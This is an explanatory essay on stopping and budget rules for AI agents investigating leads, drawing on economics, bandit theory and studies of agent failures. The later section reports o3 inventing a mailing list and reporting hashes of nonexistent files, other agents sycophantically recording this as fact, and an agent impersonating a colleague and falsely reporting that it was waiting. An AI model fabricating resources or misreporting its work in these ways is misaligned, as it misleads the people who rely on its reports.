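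μ*s* / [(μ + 1)(*g* − *s*) + μ*s*],

where *s* is the safe income, *g* the average income from a good risky machine, and μ the player's discount rate divided by the rate of payments. A player who discounts the future by 5% an hour has μ = 0.1 and should go on until the probability is only 1%. From even odds, that takes 9.2 hours. For an AI agent, finding one faulty customer record is like the lead that pays once, and finding a reliable source of data is like the machine that keeps paying. The second deserves more patience.

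In this model, when several investigators work on the same question and see one another's results, each is tempted to let the others do the searching. Keller and colleagues show that the group experiments too little in any equilibrium where investigators respond only to the current probability.

People seem to follow the broad outline of the theory. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) gave volunteers a version of the game. Participants tried the risky option less as failures accumulated. They also tried it less when they knew that their partners' option was of the same quality as their own, which is consistent with leaving the work to others. In an earlier experiment that Hoelzemann and Klein cite, by Hudja and Woods, people playing alone explored less than the theory predicts. In another, by Gans, Knox and Croson, the rule that best described people's choices was to switch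 after a fixed number of failures in a row. That rule is reasonable when each failure is equally strong evidence against the option, but the right number depends on the starting probability, the size of the prize and the resources each attempt takes.

### Where looking one step ahead is not enough

The one-step rule works for the tickets and the silent search because no later step is worth more than the next one. When a later step is worth more, an agent that looks only one step ahead can quit too soon.

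Take the earlier lead with only a 2% chance of being true. A single 90% test is worth 0 there, because even a positive result leaves the lead too improbable to act on. But if a second test is also positive, the probability is 62% and acting is worth 42.3. Two positives in a row have a probability of 0.026, so the plan of acting only after both is worth

0.026 × 42.3 ≈ 1.1.

The agent needs the second test only if the first is positive, so it runs 1.12 tests on average. The plan is worthwhile if each test costs less than about 0.98. An agent using the one-step rule would never run the first test, even if it cost only 0.01.

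The same thing can happen in a search with a limited number of places to look. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fault is somewhere in a folder of ten files, with each file equally likely to contain it. Finding the fault is worth 100 and each check costs 6. The first check has a 5% chance of success, so its expected value is only 5 and it fails the one-step rule. Searching until the fault turns up or the files run out takes 7.75 checks on average, at a cost of 46.5. The search succeeds half the time, so its expected value is 50, which leaves an average gain of 3.5.

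After eight empty files, the probability that the folder contains the fault has dropped from 50% to 17%, but the probability that the next file contains it has risen from 5% to 8.3%, because only two files in the folder remain unchecked. An agent that abandons the folder because the lead looks worse would be giving up just when each check is worth more than the effort it takes.

Callaway and colleagues note that the one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before, and otherwise deliberates too little. They tested their learned method on a task of predicting one of two outcomes, with a penalty for each observation. Across all the penalties at which more than one observation was worthwhile, the method scored 6.8% to 35.8% better than the one-step rule, with an average of 20.3%.

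The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz identified a general form of the problem in 1984, when they showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that free information never does harm in this setting, so its returns must increase over some range unless it is useless altogether. Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states and signals, but *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives sufficient conditions for their result in a more general framework.

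*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains why this happens. Each action is best over a range of probabilities, and an observation that barely changes the agent's belief usually leaves it in the same range. A positive result from a test that is right only 51% of the time would raise the lead's probability from 2% to 2.1%, and the agent would still drop it.

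But the result depends on how the amount of information is measured and which information the agent gets. Whitmeyer measures the amount by how far the observation is expected to move the agent's beliefs, and proves that if the agent gets the most useful information of a given amount, even the first small amount has a positive value. If it gets the least useful, the first small amount is almost always worthless. For the 2% lead, a check that reveals the truth one time in a hundred and otherwise shows nothing is worth a hundredth of the value of perfect information, or 0.016, which is more than the 51% test is worth. An agent with an unlikely lead and a small budget should therefore prefer a check with a small chance of settling the question to one that reliably gives weak evidence.

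Without such a check, the agent can guard against quitting too soon by valuing short plans as well as single steps. For the 2% lead, it would calculate the value of a one-test plan, a two-test plan and a three-test plan, and start testing if any of them is worth more than the resources it is expected to use.

### Learning when to stop

Calculating the full value of continuing is rarely practical when each step offers many options. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, trained neural networks to estimate that value. Before each in a series of scientific measurements, their program decides whether to continue and, if so, what to measure. Its reward is the information gained, calculated from how far the measurements have shifted its probability estimates, minus the cost of the measurements.

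Cheng and Huan prove that, for any way of choosing measurements, the best rule is to stop exactly when the reward for stopping is at least the expected value of continuing. They contrast this with the common practice of stopping when some measure crosses a fixed threshold. In an illustration with a threshold of 1.8, one series of experiments stopped after the first measurement and missed higher rewards at the second and third. Another never reached the threshold and continued past its best point, and a third stopped near its peak only by chance.

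Training the program to stop at the right time was difficult. Early in training it chose poor measurements, so it learned that continuing was worth little. It then stopped before reaching the later measurements that would have corrected its estimate. Cheng and Huan dealt with this by forcing the program to continue at first, whatever it estimated, and gradually letting its estimates determine when it stopped.

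The difference was clearest in a simulated search for a source of pollution, using a moving sensor that could take up to four measurements. Each move limits where the sensor can go next, so the value of an early measurement depends on the later ones. With a penalty of 0.5 per measurement, the program with ordinary training stopped after about 2.4 measurements on average. The program that had been forced to continue learned to stop after slightly more than three, and earned a higher reward. In one pair of runs, the first program stopped after two measurements and scored −0.56, while the second took three and scored 2.20.

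The forced start did not always help. At a cost of 0.8, the two programs stopped at different points but earned similar rewards, and on a simpler problem with one unknown number, both came close to the best possible result. The reward also counts any change in belief as a gain, so an agent could keep investigating to learn things that would not affect its decisions. Cheng and Huan suggest tying the reward to a particular goal as an extension. The training trap seems likely to arise elsewhere, since any agent that learns when to stop while it is still bad at investigating will underestimate what a longer investigation could achieve.

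### Money already spent

None of these rules depends on how much the agent has already spent. If it has spent *S*, stopping leaves it with (value of stopping − *S*) and continuing leaves it with (value of continuing − *S*), so *S* cancels when the two are compared. Cheng and Huan confirm this in their setting. They score the same task in two ways, once with all past costs charged at the end and once with only future costs in the comparison, and get identical stopping points.

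Past spending of this kind is a sunk cost, and refunding it would not change whether to stop or continue. At the ticket machine, a player who has spent 0.20 on ten tickets, the best of which shows 0.75, should buy an eleventh, while a player whose first ticket shows 0.85 should cash it in.

The refund is a useful test because past work often matters for reasons other than what it cost. After four silent hours on the lead that began at 50%, the agent has spent 20 and the probability has fallen to 12%. Returning the 20 would leave the probability at 12%. The silence lowered the probability only because the agent was searching. If its search program had crashed at the start, the agent would still have spent 20, but the probability would have stayed at 50%.

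Past work can also be a reason to continue. In the folder of ten files, finding the first eight empty makes the ninth a better prospect. Past work may also have reduced the amount left to do. A repair that takes 15 units of work and is worth only 12 is not worth starting. But if the agent learns that it takes 15 only after doing 10, it should finish, because 5 more units will complete a repair worth 12.

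A long, inconclusive investigation can be a sign that the test is less reliable than the agent thought. If a test is right 90% of the time, an agent that stops once one answer is two results ahead will have a level score after ten results in only about one in 5,300 runs. An agent in that position should start to suspect that the test is less accurate than 90%, and that further results will be worth less. Wald's test with a known error rate leaves no room for this suspicion, so a level score after ten results puts the agent exactly where it began. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) explains that with constant bounds, the expected remaining time depends only on the current evidence.

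Fudenberg and colleagues analyse a related case, in which someone must choose between two options without knowing how much better one of them is. If the evidence is still balanced after a long investigation, the options are probably nearly equal, and choosing the wrong one would do little harm. The person should therefore require less evidence to decide as time passes, with the threshold for choosing either option shrinking towards zero, eventually in inverse proportion to the time spent. Quick decisions are therefore more likely to be correct than slow ones, as many laboratory experiments on human choice have found.

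They also prove that almost any pattern of stopping would be optimal for some cost of time, if that cost can change freely during the investigation. So an observer who knows only that an agent spent six hours on a lead can't tell whether it should have stopped sooner.

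## How should a limited budget be divided among several leads?

An agent often has several leads at once, and any budget it uses on one is unavailable for the others. The shop's coding agent might have three candidate repairs for the checkout page, each needing a different amount of testing, and be able to install only one. It then has to choose which to test first and when to stop testing.

### Pandora's box

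Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved a version of this problem that economists call Pandora's box. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a prize inside. She knows what each box costs to open and the odds of each prize it might hold. She can open the boxes in any order and stop at any time, but she keeps only the best prize she has found.

Comparing every possible plan quickly becomes impractical as the number of boxes grows. Weitzman proved that the searcher needs only one number for each box, its reservation value. This is the sure payoff *z* at which she would be indifferent between taking it and first paying to open the box. Opening the box helps her only if the prize is larger than *z*, so *z* is the number that satisfies

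cost of opening = expected excess of the prize over *z* = E[max(prize − *z*, 0)].

The best policy is to open the boxes in descending order of *z* and stop once the best prize found exceeds the *z* of every box still closed. The ticket machine is the special case in which all the boxes are alike. A ticket priced at 0.02 has a reservation value of 0.8, which is the threshold for cashing in.

If a box pays *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, the equation becomes *c* = *p*(*R* − *z*), and so

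*z* = *R* − *c*/*p*.

Suppose lead A costs $2 to investigate and has a 0.1 probability of paying $100, while lead B costs $5 and has a 0.5 probability of paying $50. The agent should start with A because its reservation value is 100 − 2/0.1 = $80, compared with 50 − 5/0.5 = $40 for B. This holds even though B, taken alone, has a higher expected gain ($20, compared with $8 for A).

| Order | Average prize | Average cost | Average net gain |
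|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 32.5 | 6.5 | 26 |
| B first | 32.5 | 7 | 25.5 |

Both orders end with the same prize. If the agent starts with A, it has a one-in-ten chance of finding 100, and it can then stop without investigating B. If it starts with B and finds 50, it should still investigate A, because a 10% chance of gaining another 50 is worth more than 2, so it always ends up investigating both.

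In Weitzman's example, a company is choosing between two new production methods. The alpha process costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega process costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop, has the higher average return and can't fail completely. The company should still develop omega first, because omega's reservation value is 140 and alpha's is 70, ignoring development time.

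A reservation value depends only on the prizes above it. Making a box's good outcomes better moves it earlier in the order, but making its bad outcomes worse doesn't change its place, because the searcher can always fall back on something else. Long shots with large prizes therefore tend to come early, though their place can depend on very small probabilities, which are hard to estimate. If A's chance of success were 3% instead of 10%, its reservation value would drop from 80 to 33 and B should go first.

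When all the prizes are equal, the formula puts the lead with the highest probability of success per unit of budget first. A one-minute check with a 5% chance of finding the fault should come before a ten-minute check with a 40% chance, because its chance per minute is 5% rather than 4%.

Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, describe a later proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that makes the rule easier to understand. Imagine a sponsor who pays for opening every box. In return, whenever the searcher keeps a prize above its box's *z*, the sponsor takes the excess. By the definition of *z*, the sponsor breaks even on average if the searcher always keeps such prizes, and otherwise loses money. The searcher can now open everything for nothing, but A is worth at most 80 to her and B at most 40. On average, the better of the two is worth

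(0.1 × 80) + (0.9 × 0.5 × 40) = 26.

No policy can earn more than 26 without the sponsor, because the sponsor never makes a profit. Weitzman's rule earns exactly 26 because it never passes up a prize larger than its box's *z*. Starting with B earns 0.5 less on average, because with probability 0.05 the agent finds 50 in B and then 100 in A, and so gives up the 10 by which B's prize exceeds its *z*.

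The one-step rule would choose B here because B offers the larger immediate gain. The loss is small in this case, but *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) notes that it can be arbitrarily large with other sets of boxes.

### What the rule assumes

Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize". It requires the searcher to know the odds for each box, but an AI agent usually has to estimate them. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), one small language model that was told the odds matched the best policy in 94% of such puzzles.

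The rule also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Suppose the shop's agent can search a log at a cost of 1. The search earns nothing but shows whether lead A is true. Treated as a box, it has a reservation value of −1, so an agent following the rule would never open it. But searching the log first raises the average net gain from 26 to 26.8, because nine times out of ten it shows that A is false and the agent can skip investigating it. Leads that share a premise are also linked. If four suspected faults all involve the configuration file, the agent should check that the file exists before it investigates any of them.

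When boxes can be linked in any way, the problem becomes very hard. Beyhaghi and Cai report that no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would earn. A practical response is to recalculate every reservation value after each result. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, do this for problems such as tuning a machine-learning program, where testing one setting gives information about similar ones. Their rule stops testing when no remaining test has an expected improvement greater than its cost. They prove that, on average, it does no worse than stopping after the first test. In their experiments, many other stopping rules did worse than that.

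Another assumption is that the agent must investigate a lead before acting on it. If this isn't required for B, the agent should investigate A and, if A fails, act on B without checking it. This is worth 30.5 instead of 26, because B is then the only lead left and the agent would act on it anyway. Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that allowing this can change both the best order and the best time to stop. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, and notes that the best order for two boxes can depend on what a third contains. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, the best plan that fixes beforehand which boxes the agent would take unopened still always earns at least 80% of the maximum.

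Finally, the rule assumes the agent can open any number of boxes. If it has time for only one lead, it should choose B, which is worth 20 on its own. A's advantage was that a success would make investigating B unnecessary, and that saves nothing if the agent can't investigate both.

### Leads with several stages

Opening a box reveals everything at once, but an agent can usually investigate a lead a little and then decide whether to continue. The British statistician John Gittins solved this more general problem in the 1970s. A lead's Gittins index is the guaranteed payoff that would leave an agent indifferent between taking that payoff now and working on the lead for at least one more step, with the same payoff still available afterwards. For a closed box, the index is the reservation value.

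Consider a lead that starts with a quick look, costing 1. The look is promising 20% of the time, and a full test, costing 10, then has a 50% chance of finding a prize of 100. If the look is unpromising, there is no prize. An agent that had to pay for both stages together would spend 11 for a 10% chance of 100, and should leave the lead alone. If it can stop after the look, the lead has an index of 70. With a sure 70 in hand, a full test after a promising look would gain

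(0.5 × 30) − 10 = 5,

and a 20% chance of gaining 5 is worth exactly the 1 that the look costs.

A promising result from the quick look raises the lead's index to 80, and an unpromising one makes the lead worthless. An agent that also has lead B, with an index of 40, should therefore start with the quick look and switch to B if either stage gives a bad result. This plan is worth 25 on average, compared with 20 for B alone.

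Scully and Terenin prove that always working on the lead with the highest index is optimal if the leads are independent, a lead changes only when the agent works on it, and the agent has only one way to continue each lead. The agent has to recalculate only the index of the lead it just worked on. It switches when that index falls below another lead's, however much of the budget it has already used on that lead. If the agent can choose how to continue a lead, for example with a quick test or a thorough one, the index still exists but following it may no longer be optimal, because the right test can depend on how good the other leads are.

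### The shadow price of a cap

So far each check has had a price. Suppose instead that the shop's owner allows four hours of work in total, charges nothing for them, and lets the agent collect the payoff from every lead that succeeds. The agent gives two leads to two helper programs and has to fix their hours in advance. As in the silent search described earlier, a live lead pays 100 and succeeds at a rate of 0.5 an hour. The strong lead is live with probability 0.5 and the weak one with probability 0.2. With *x* hours for the strong lead and *y* for the weak one, the expected payoff is

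50(1 − e^(−0.5*x*)) + 20(1 − e^(−0.5*y*)), with *x* + *y* ≤ 4.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to subtract a charge λ for every hour used and then find the charge at which the agent would choose to use exactly four hours. At the best split, the next moment of work on either lead must add the same amount, since otherwise moving a few minutes from one to the other would raise the total. So

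25e^(−0.5*x*) = 10e^(−0.5*y*) = λ.

This gives 2.9 hours to the strong lead and 1.1 to the weak one, for an expected payoff of 46.7. An equal split would yield 44.2, and giving all four hours to the strong lead would yield 43.2.

The charge λ is the shadow price of the cap, meaning how much the best achievable result would improve per extra hour if the owner raised the cap slightly. It is 5.8 an hour with a cap of four hours and 2.1 with a cap of eight, so an owner who pays 5 for an hour of computing should allow more than four hours but fewer than eight. A positive shadow price also means that the agent would do better with a larger budget, which matters for power-seeking.

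If an hour costs more on one lead than on the other, the agent should compare the gain per dollar and spend each dollar where it adds most. A lead gets nothing if its first dollar would add less than the shadow price. In the example, the weak lead gets no time if the cap is below about 1.8 hours.

This method relies on diminishing returns, and it can fail when a single check uses a large share of the budget. Suppose an agent has $10 to spend. One check costs $6 and adds 9 units of value, while two others cost $5 each and add 7 units each. The first has the highest gain per dollar, but after buying it the agent can't afford either of the others. Buying the other two would add 14 units instead of 9.

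*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) used a shadow price to divide money among the stages of a programming job (planning, breaking down the task, writing the code and refining it). This allocation problem has the same form as dividing a budget among leads, although the stages are parts of one job rather than rivals. A language model estimated how many tokens each stage would need to reach about 50% and about 90% of its potential quality. An ordinary algorithm then fitted a curve to the estimates and found the shadow price at which total spending across the stages equaled the budget.

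Hamri and Talgam-Cohen compared this with asking the same model to divide the money directly. On 150 programming tasks, with half the money an unlimited run would use, the better version of their method kept 94.4% of the unlimited run's quality, while the model's own split kept 88.1%. On a question-answering job, it also beat the model's split by 9.5 percentage points but did no better than dividing the money equally. The language model seems to have been better at estimating what each stage needed than at working out the allocation.

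### Learning the odds under a cap

The calculations above assume that the agent knows how useful each kind of work is. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies an agent that must learn this while spending its budget. In each round the agent chooses an action, then sees the reward and how much of each resource the action used. The run ends when the total use of any resource exceeds its budget. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) connects this setting with language-model agents, for which every reasoning step or tool call uses resources that later decisions will need.

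When an agent has separate limits on different resources, repeating the single best action can be a poor plan. Suppose one kind of search uses only database credits and another uses only computing time. Each search uses one unit and produces a value of 1. With 100 units of each resource, an agent gets a total value of 100 by repeating one kind of search and 200 by alternating between the two.

One of the algorithms in *Bandits with Knapsacks* keeps an internal price for each resource and adjusts it as the resource runs down. In every round it makes optimistic estimates of what each action would earn and use, and chooses the action with the most reward for its priced cost. With *m* actions, a smallest budget of *B* and a best achievable total of OPT, its expected shortfall is at most about

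√(*m* × OPT) + OPT × √(*m*/*B*),

leaving out logarithmic factors. If every budget is 100 times larger, the shortfall as a share of the best total becomes about ten times smaller. Badanidiyuru and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

The guarantee applies to actions that an agent can repeat many times with the same odds, such as querying one of several data sources. Investigating a single suspected bug is different, because the agent has nothing more to gain once it has confirmed the bug or ruled it out. The guarantee is also of little use with a small budget, since the agent may spend much of it before learning which actions are worthwhile.

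### Why a cap alone gives no reason to stop

A price and a cap can produce the same division among leads, but they affect stopping differently. Under a cap alone, unused budget is worth nothing, so any check that could improve the decision is worth making, however small the improvement. With only its $50 cap, the shop's agent should run even the earlier $3 check that gains $2, and continue until the money runs out or no possible result could change its choice.

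A budget cap makes leads compete only while there are more useful checks than the agent can run within it. Once the budget covers them all, the shadow price of the budget is zero because more of it would add nothing, and the agent has no reason to leave out even the least useful check. An operator might regard running them all as over-commitment, but the agent's instructions give it an incentive to do so.

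The ticket machine shows what this wastes. Suppose tickets are free but the player can take at most five. The player should take all five, even if the first is worth 0.97, and the best will be worth 0.83 on average. A player who pays 0.02 a ticket and stops at the first one worth at least 0.8 also buys five on average, but ends with a ticket worth 0.9 on average. The second player's ticket is better because that player stops early in lucky runs and continues for longer in unlucky ones.

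An operator with many tasks can get the same benefit by limiting average spending across tasks rather than the amount spent on each one. Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* that Weitzman's rule remains optimal under an average budget if the agent multiplies every cost by a suitable number λ before calculating the reservation values. A smaller budget means a larger λ and less searching. If tickets are free but limited to an average of *n*, the player should stop once a ticket is worth at least 1 − 1/*n*, as if each ticket cost 1/(2*n*²). This shadow price is 0.02 for an average limit of five and 0.005 for a limit of ten. With a limit of five, the player therefore behaves exactly like the one who pays 0.02 per ticket.

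*Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) proves a similar result that also covers searches with several stages and other limits that only have to hold on average. To meet such a limit exactly, the agent may have to choose randomly between two tie-breaking rules.

A limit on average spending still allows a single run to go far over it. The player who stops at 0.8 buys more than 20 tickets in about one run out of 87. If one such run would do serious harm, the operator also needs a cap on each run, set high enough that the agent usually stops because of the price before it reaches the cap.

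Some systems rank options by expected improvement divided by cost. This ranking doesn't give a reason to stop, and it stays the same if every cost rises a thousandfold. Leads A and B both score 5 per unit of cost, although A should go first. Xie and Astudillo's paper cites a proof that this ranking can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because it may keep choosing low-cost checks that achieve little.

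### Keeping a reserve for new leads

Even when a cap is the only constraint, an agent can have a reason to keep some of its budget in reserve, because a test result, a reply from a colleague or a new error report may suggest a better lead than those it has now. Weitzman noted that his model leaves out new opportunities, and Beyhaghi and Cai still left boxes that appear and disappear over time for future work. Scully and Terenin report that following the highest index is generally not optimal if new leads can arrive in any pattern. It remains optimal in some cases, such as minimising the average delay when jobs arrive at random at a steady rate.

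Suppose the shop's agent has $10 left. Its only current lead would use all of it and is worth 6 on average. A long test that finishes in an hour has a 30% chance of revealing a new lead, which would also need $10 and would be worth 40. If the current lead will expire within the hour, keeping the money is worth 0.3 × 40 = 12, so the agent should wait. It should spend the money now only if the chance of a new lead is below 15%. If the current lead will still be available after the hour, the agent can fall back on it, and waiting is worth

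(0.3 × 40) + (0.7 × 6) = 16.2.

It should then wait unless the delay itself would cost the shop more than 10.2.

An agent should usually keep a smaller reserve as the end of the run approaches. Suppose it has three hours left and enough budget for one more investigation. Each hour brings one new lead, equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, which the agent must take at once or lose. In the last hour it should take whatever arrives, which is worth 50 on average, so in the second hour it should accept only a lead worth more than 50. Following this policy from the second hour yields 62.5 on average, so in the first hour it should accept only a lead worth more than 62.5. Over all three hours, the policy yields 69.5 on average, compared with 50 for always taking the first lead.

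Each of these thresholds is also a shadow price, because it equals the value of saving the last investigation. That value depends on the agent being able to use the investigation later. If there were a 50% chance that the harness would end the run after the first hour, saving the investigation would be worth only 31.25, and the agent should accept any first lead worth more than that.

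## Why do AI agents keep following false leads?

The stopping rules and budgets described so far all use the agent's own probabilities. If an agent is sure of something false, it can follow every rule correctly and still waste its effort. A well-documented example comes from AI Digest's AI Village, a project that gives several agents each a computer, internet access, access to a group chat and an open-ended goal, and publishes what they do.

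### The 93-person contact list

In May 2025, AI Village let its agents choose their next goal, and they decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Four agents ended up working on this for two hours a day: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* recounts that o3, which had already invented a budget and a phone, began to refer to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. When o3 told Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. From then on, anyone who searched for the list by name could find a file that seemed to confirm it existed.

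The belief spread through the agents' memories, which are notes that each agent writes for itself and rereads in later sessions. According to AI Village, the other agents tended to take o3's claims at face value and record them as facts. All four spent the next four days trying to recover the list. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adds that o3 reported hashes for the missing files. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so it can't be computed without the file.

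Several people told the agents in the chat that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. They also believed they had lost some sign-ups. Adam, who had entered the agents' goal on the project's website, wrote to them that one agent had probably hallucinated these sign-ups and the others had then recorded them in memory. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet's version added three venues, and o3's eventually included some media outlets. After four days the agents accepted that the list had never existed. The event took place anyway, and 23 people came.

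According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, every agent lost more than eight hours. She says the belief spread because the agents were sycophantic and agreed with one another too readily. The list may have begun with a habit she describes in o3, which often wrote plausible placeholder data when it couldn't find real data and later forgot that it was fake.

The case shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often, since the project ran one copy of each model with one set of memories. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, which joined late in 2025, had not invented resources in this way. Studies from 2026 still find newer agents basing further work on false beliefs, though usually less dramatic ones.

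### How confidence weakens the case for checking

An agent that is too sure of a lead tends to check it too little before acting, and to search too long when the lead requires a search. Both errors follow from rules that work well when the agent's probabilities are right.

The earlier lead costs 20 to act on and yields 100 if it is true. If the evidence supports a probability of only 10% but the agent believes 90%, acting at once appears to be worth 70. If the agent ran the 90% accurate test, a positive result would raise its belief to 99% and a negative one would lower it to 50%, where acting still appears to be worth 30. The agent would act after either result, so it values the test at 0 and skips it. At a probability of 10%, the test is worth 5.4 and acting without it is worth −10, so overconfidence loses the agent 15.4 on average.

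Planning several tests helps only a little. Two negative results in a row would lower the agent's belief to 10%, and it would then drop the lead. The agent estimates that this plan is worth 0.9 before costs, so it will start testing only if each test costs less than about 0.76.

The value of perfect information shrinks in the same way. If the agent would otherwise act, this value is the probability that the lead is false multiplied by the 20 it would lose by acting, which is 2 at 90% confidence, 0.2 at 99% and 0.02 at 99.9%. An agent that computes its checking limit from its own beliefs therefore allows the least checking for the beliefs it is most confident in, which do the most damage when they are false.

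In a search, overconfidence instead makes an agent continue for longer. In the silent search described earlier, an agent that gives the lead a 50% chance of being live quits after 4.4 hours, and one that gives it 90% quits after 8.8 hours. The second agent expects a net gain of 75.6. If only one such lead in ten is live, it will lose 30.7 on average, and an agent that gave the lead the correct 10% chance would not have started.

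This agent does stop, but one that explains away its failures may never do so. If it blames every failed search on a faulty search tool, it treats failure as equally likely whether or not the list exists. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a failed search doesn't change its belief that the list exists.

An agent can become overconfident in a lead by counting copied memories as independent evidence. Suppose it gives a contact list a 10% chance of existing, then finds that three colleagues remember it. If the memories are independent and each is nine times as likely if the list exists as if it doesn't, together they raise the probability to 99%. If all three colleagues copied a single message, their memories count as one piece of evidence and raise the probability only to 50%. If that message was equally likely whether or not the list existed, the probability should stay at 10%.

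### False assumptions in long tasks

A false belief can do more damage the earlier an agent adopts it, because more of the later work depends on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. The earliest fault that led to the failure occurred, at the median, 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool detected that something was wrong in 31% of all the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

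In one reported case, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Two of its observations had shown that the message went to the wrong person.

Claude annotated these runs, although the team compared its annotations with human labels for most of them. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it leaves out agents that noticed contrary evidence and went on to succeed. The 88% therefore probably overstates how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

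In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the first mistake in 2,518 successful and failed runs of software repair, terminal work and biological data analysis. Agents that made a mistake failed the task 69.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases they never noticed the mistake. When nothing had visibly broken, they noticed it only about one time in seven.

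Mistakes also came in clusters. In software repair, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference presumably comes from hard tasks, where every step is more likely to be wrong. But when language models sorted the mistakes into original ones and consequences of earlier ones, they classified 69% of reasoning errors, which include false beliefs, as original. The most common kind of mistake, a faulty action such as an invalid command, usually resulted from an earlier one.

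It is harder to say how many failures begin with a false assumption. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models and had a language model sort the failures into seven categories. One category was false assumptions. For example, a database agent assumed that every table had a column for creation dates and kept inventing similar column names. False assumptions made up less than 27.5% of the failures, since that figure also includes forgotten instructions and limited memory. Some of the failures classed as accumulated errors may also have started with a false assumption, which would make the true share larger.

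*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) shows when an agent commits to a wrong idea by restarting a run many times from each step and counting how many restarts succeed. In one run, an agent was repairing a spacing fault in Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. After step 5, when it had been reading the right part of the code, 9 of 32 restarts succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the fault must lie in a different part, and none of 32 succeeded. Its action at that step was a harmless file search, so only its reasoning had changed. In another run, the agent formed a wrong idea at step 7, and its chance of success fell gradually over the roughly twenty steps it spent pursuing that idea.

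Not every failure starts this way. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) tested whether a single wrong tool call early in a run causes it to fail, and found instead that failing runs drifted gradually from the expected sequence of calls. Rahman and colleagues likewise found no decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs. For such runs, checking early assumptions may help less than checking progress at intervals.

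Agents may also fail to correct a false belief after seeing evidence against it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) measured what agents in simulated physical environments believed before an action, after it, and after seeing its result. In one example, the agents formed a strong, incorrect belief as soon as they had acted. Seeing the result moved this belief slightly in the right direction but did not correct it, and the agents chose their next action as if they had not seen the result.

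### Do language models honour sunk costs?

People often keep funding a failing project because they have already put money into it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Language models might have picked up the same tendency from the human writing they learn from. Two studies of this question reached seemingly conflicting results.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini. In the first experiment, the model played a finance executive who gave $10 million to one of two divisions and later had to divide another $20 million between them. It gave the division it had chosen an average of $14.4 million if that division was doing well and $4.7 million if it was failing. It gave a failing division slightly more, $5.2 million, when a predecessor had made the first choice. People in the original version of the experiment,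 by contrast, invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

The model behaved very differently in other set-ups. Two copies that discussed the decision as equals escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy made the decision and the other only advised. In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget.

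These later results are weaker evidence than they look. In the discussions between two copies, Barkett and colleagues report that one division received an average share of 0.992 when the copies were equals and 0.462 when one only advised. The two groups of trials were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but they give 0.487. The experiment with the struggling executive had no comparison group without the personal pressures, and an executive whose stock options depend on a division has a reason to support it that is unrelated to past spending.

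Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, isolated the effect of past spending more carefully. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B read about a project, with or without a sentence about money already invested, and decided whether to continue it. Bose tested 12 versions, which differed in whether the prompt named the psychological effect, whether the scenario was familiar or invented, and what personality the model was assigned. In nine versions, the sentence made no difference to how often the model continued. In the other three, it changed the rate by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people.

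However, Bose's prompts also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. An agent following a false lead has nobody to tell it this. The experiment therefore shows that one model ignores past spending when it is told the prospects, but it doesn't show that the model judges the prospects well after a long investigation.

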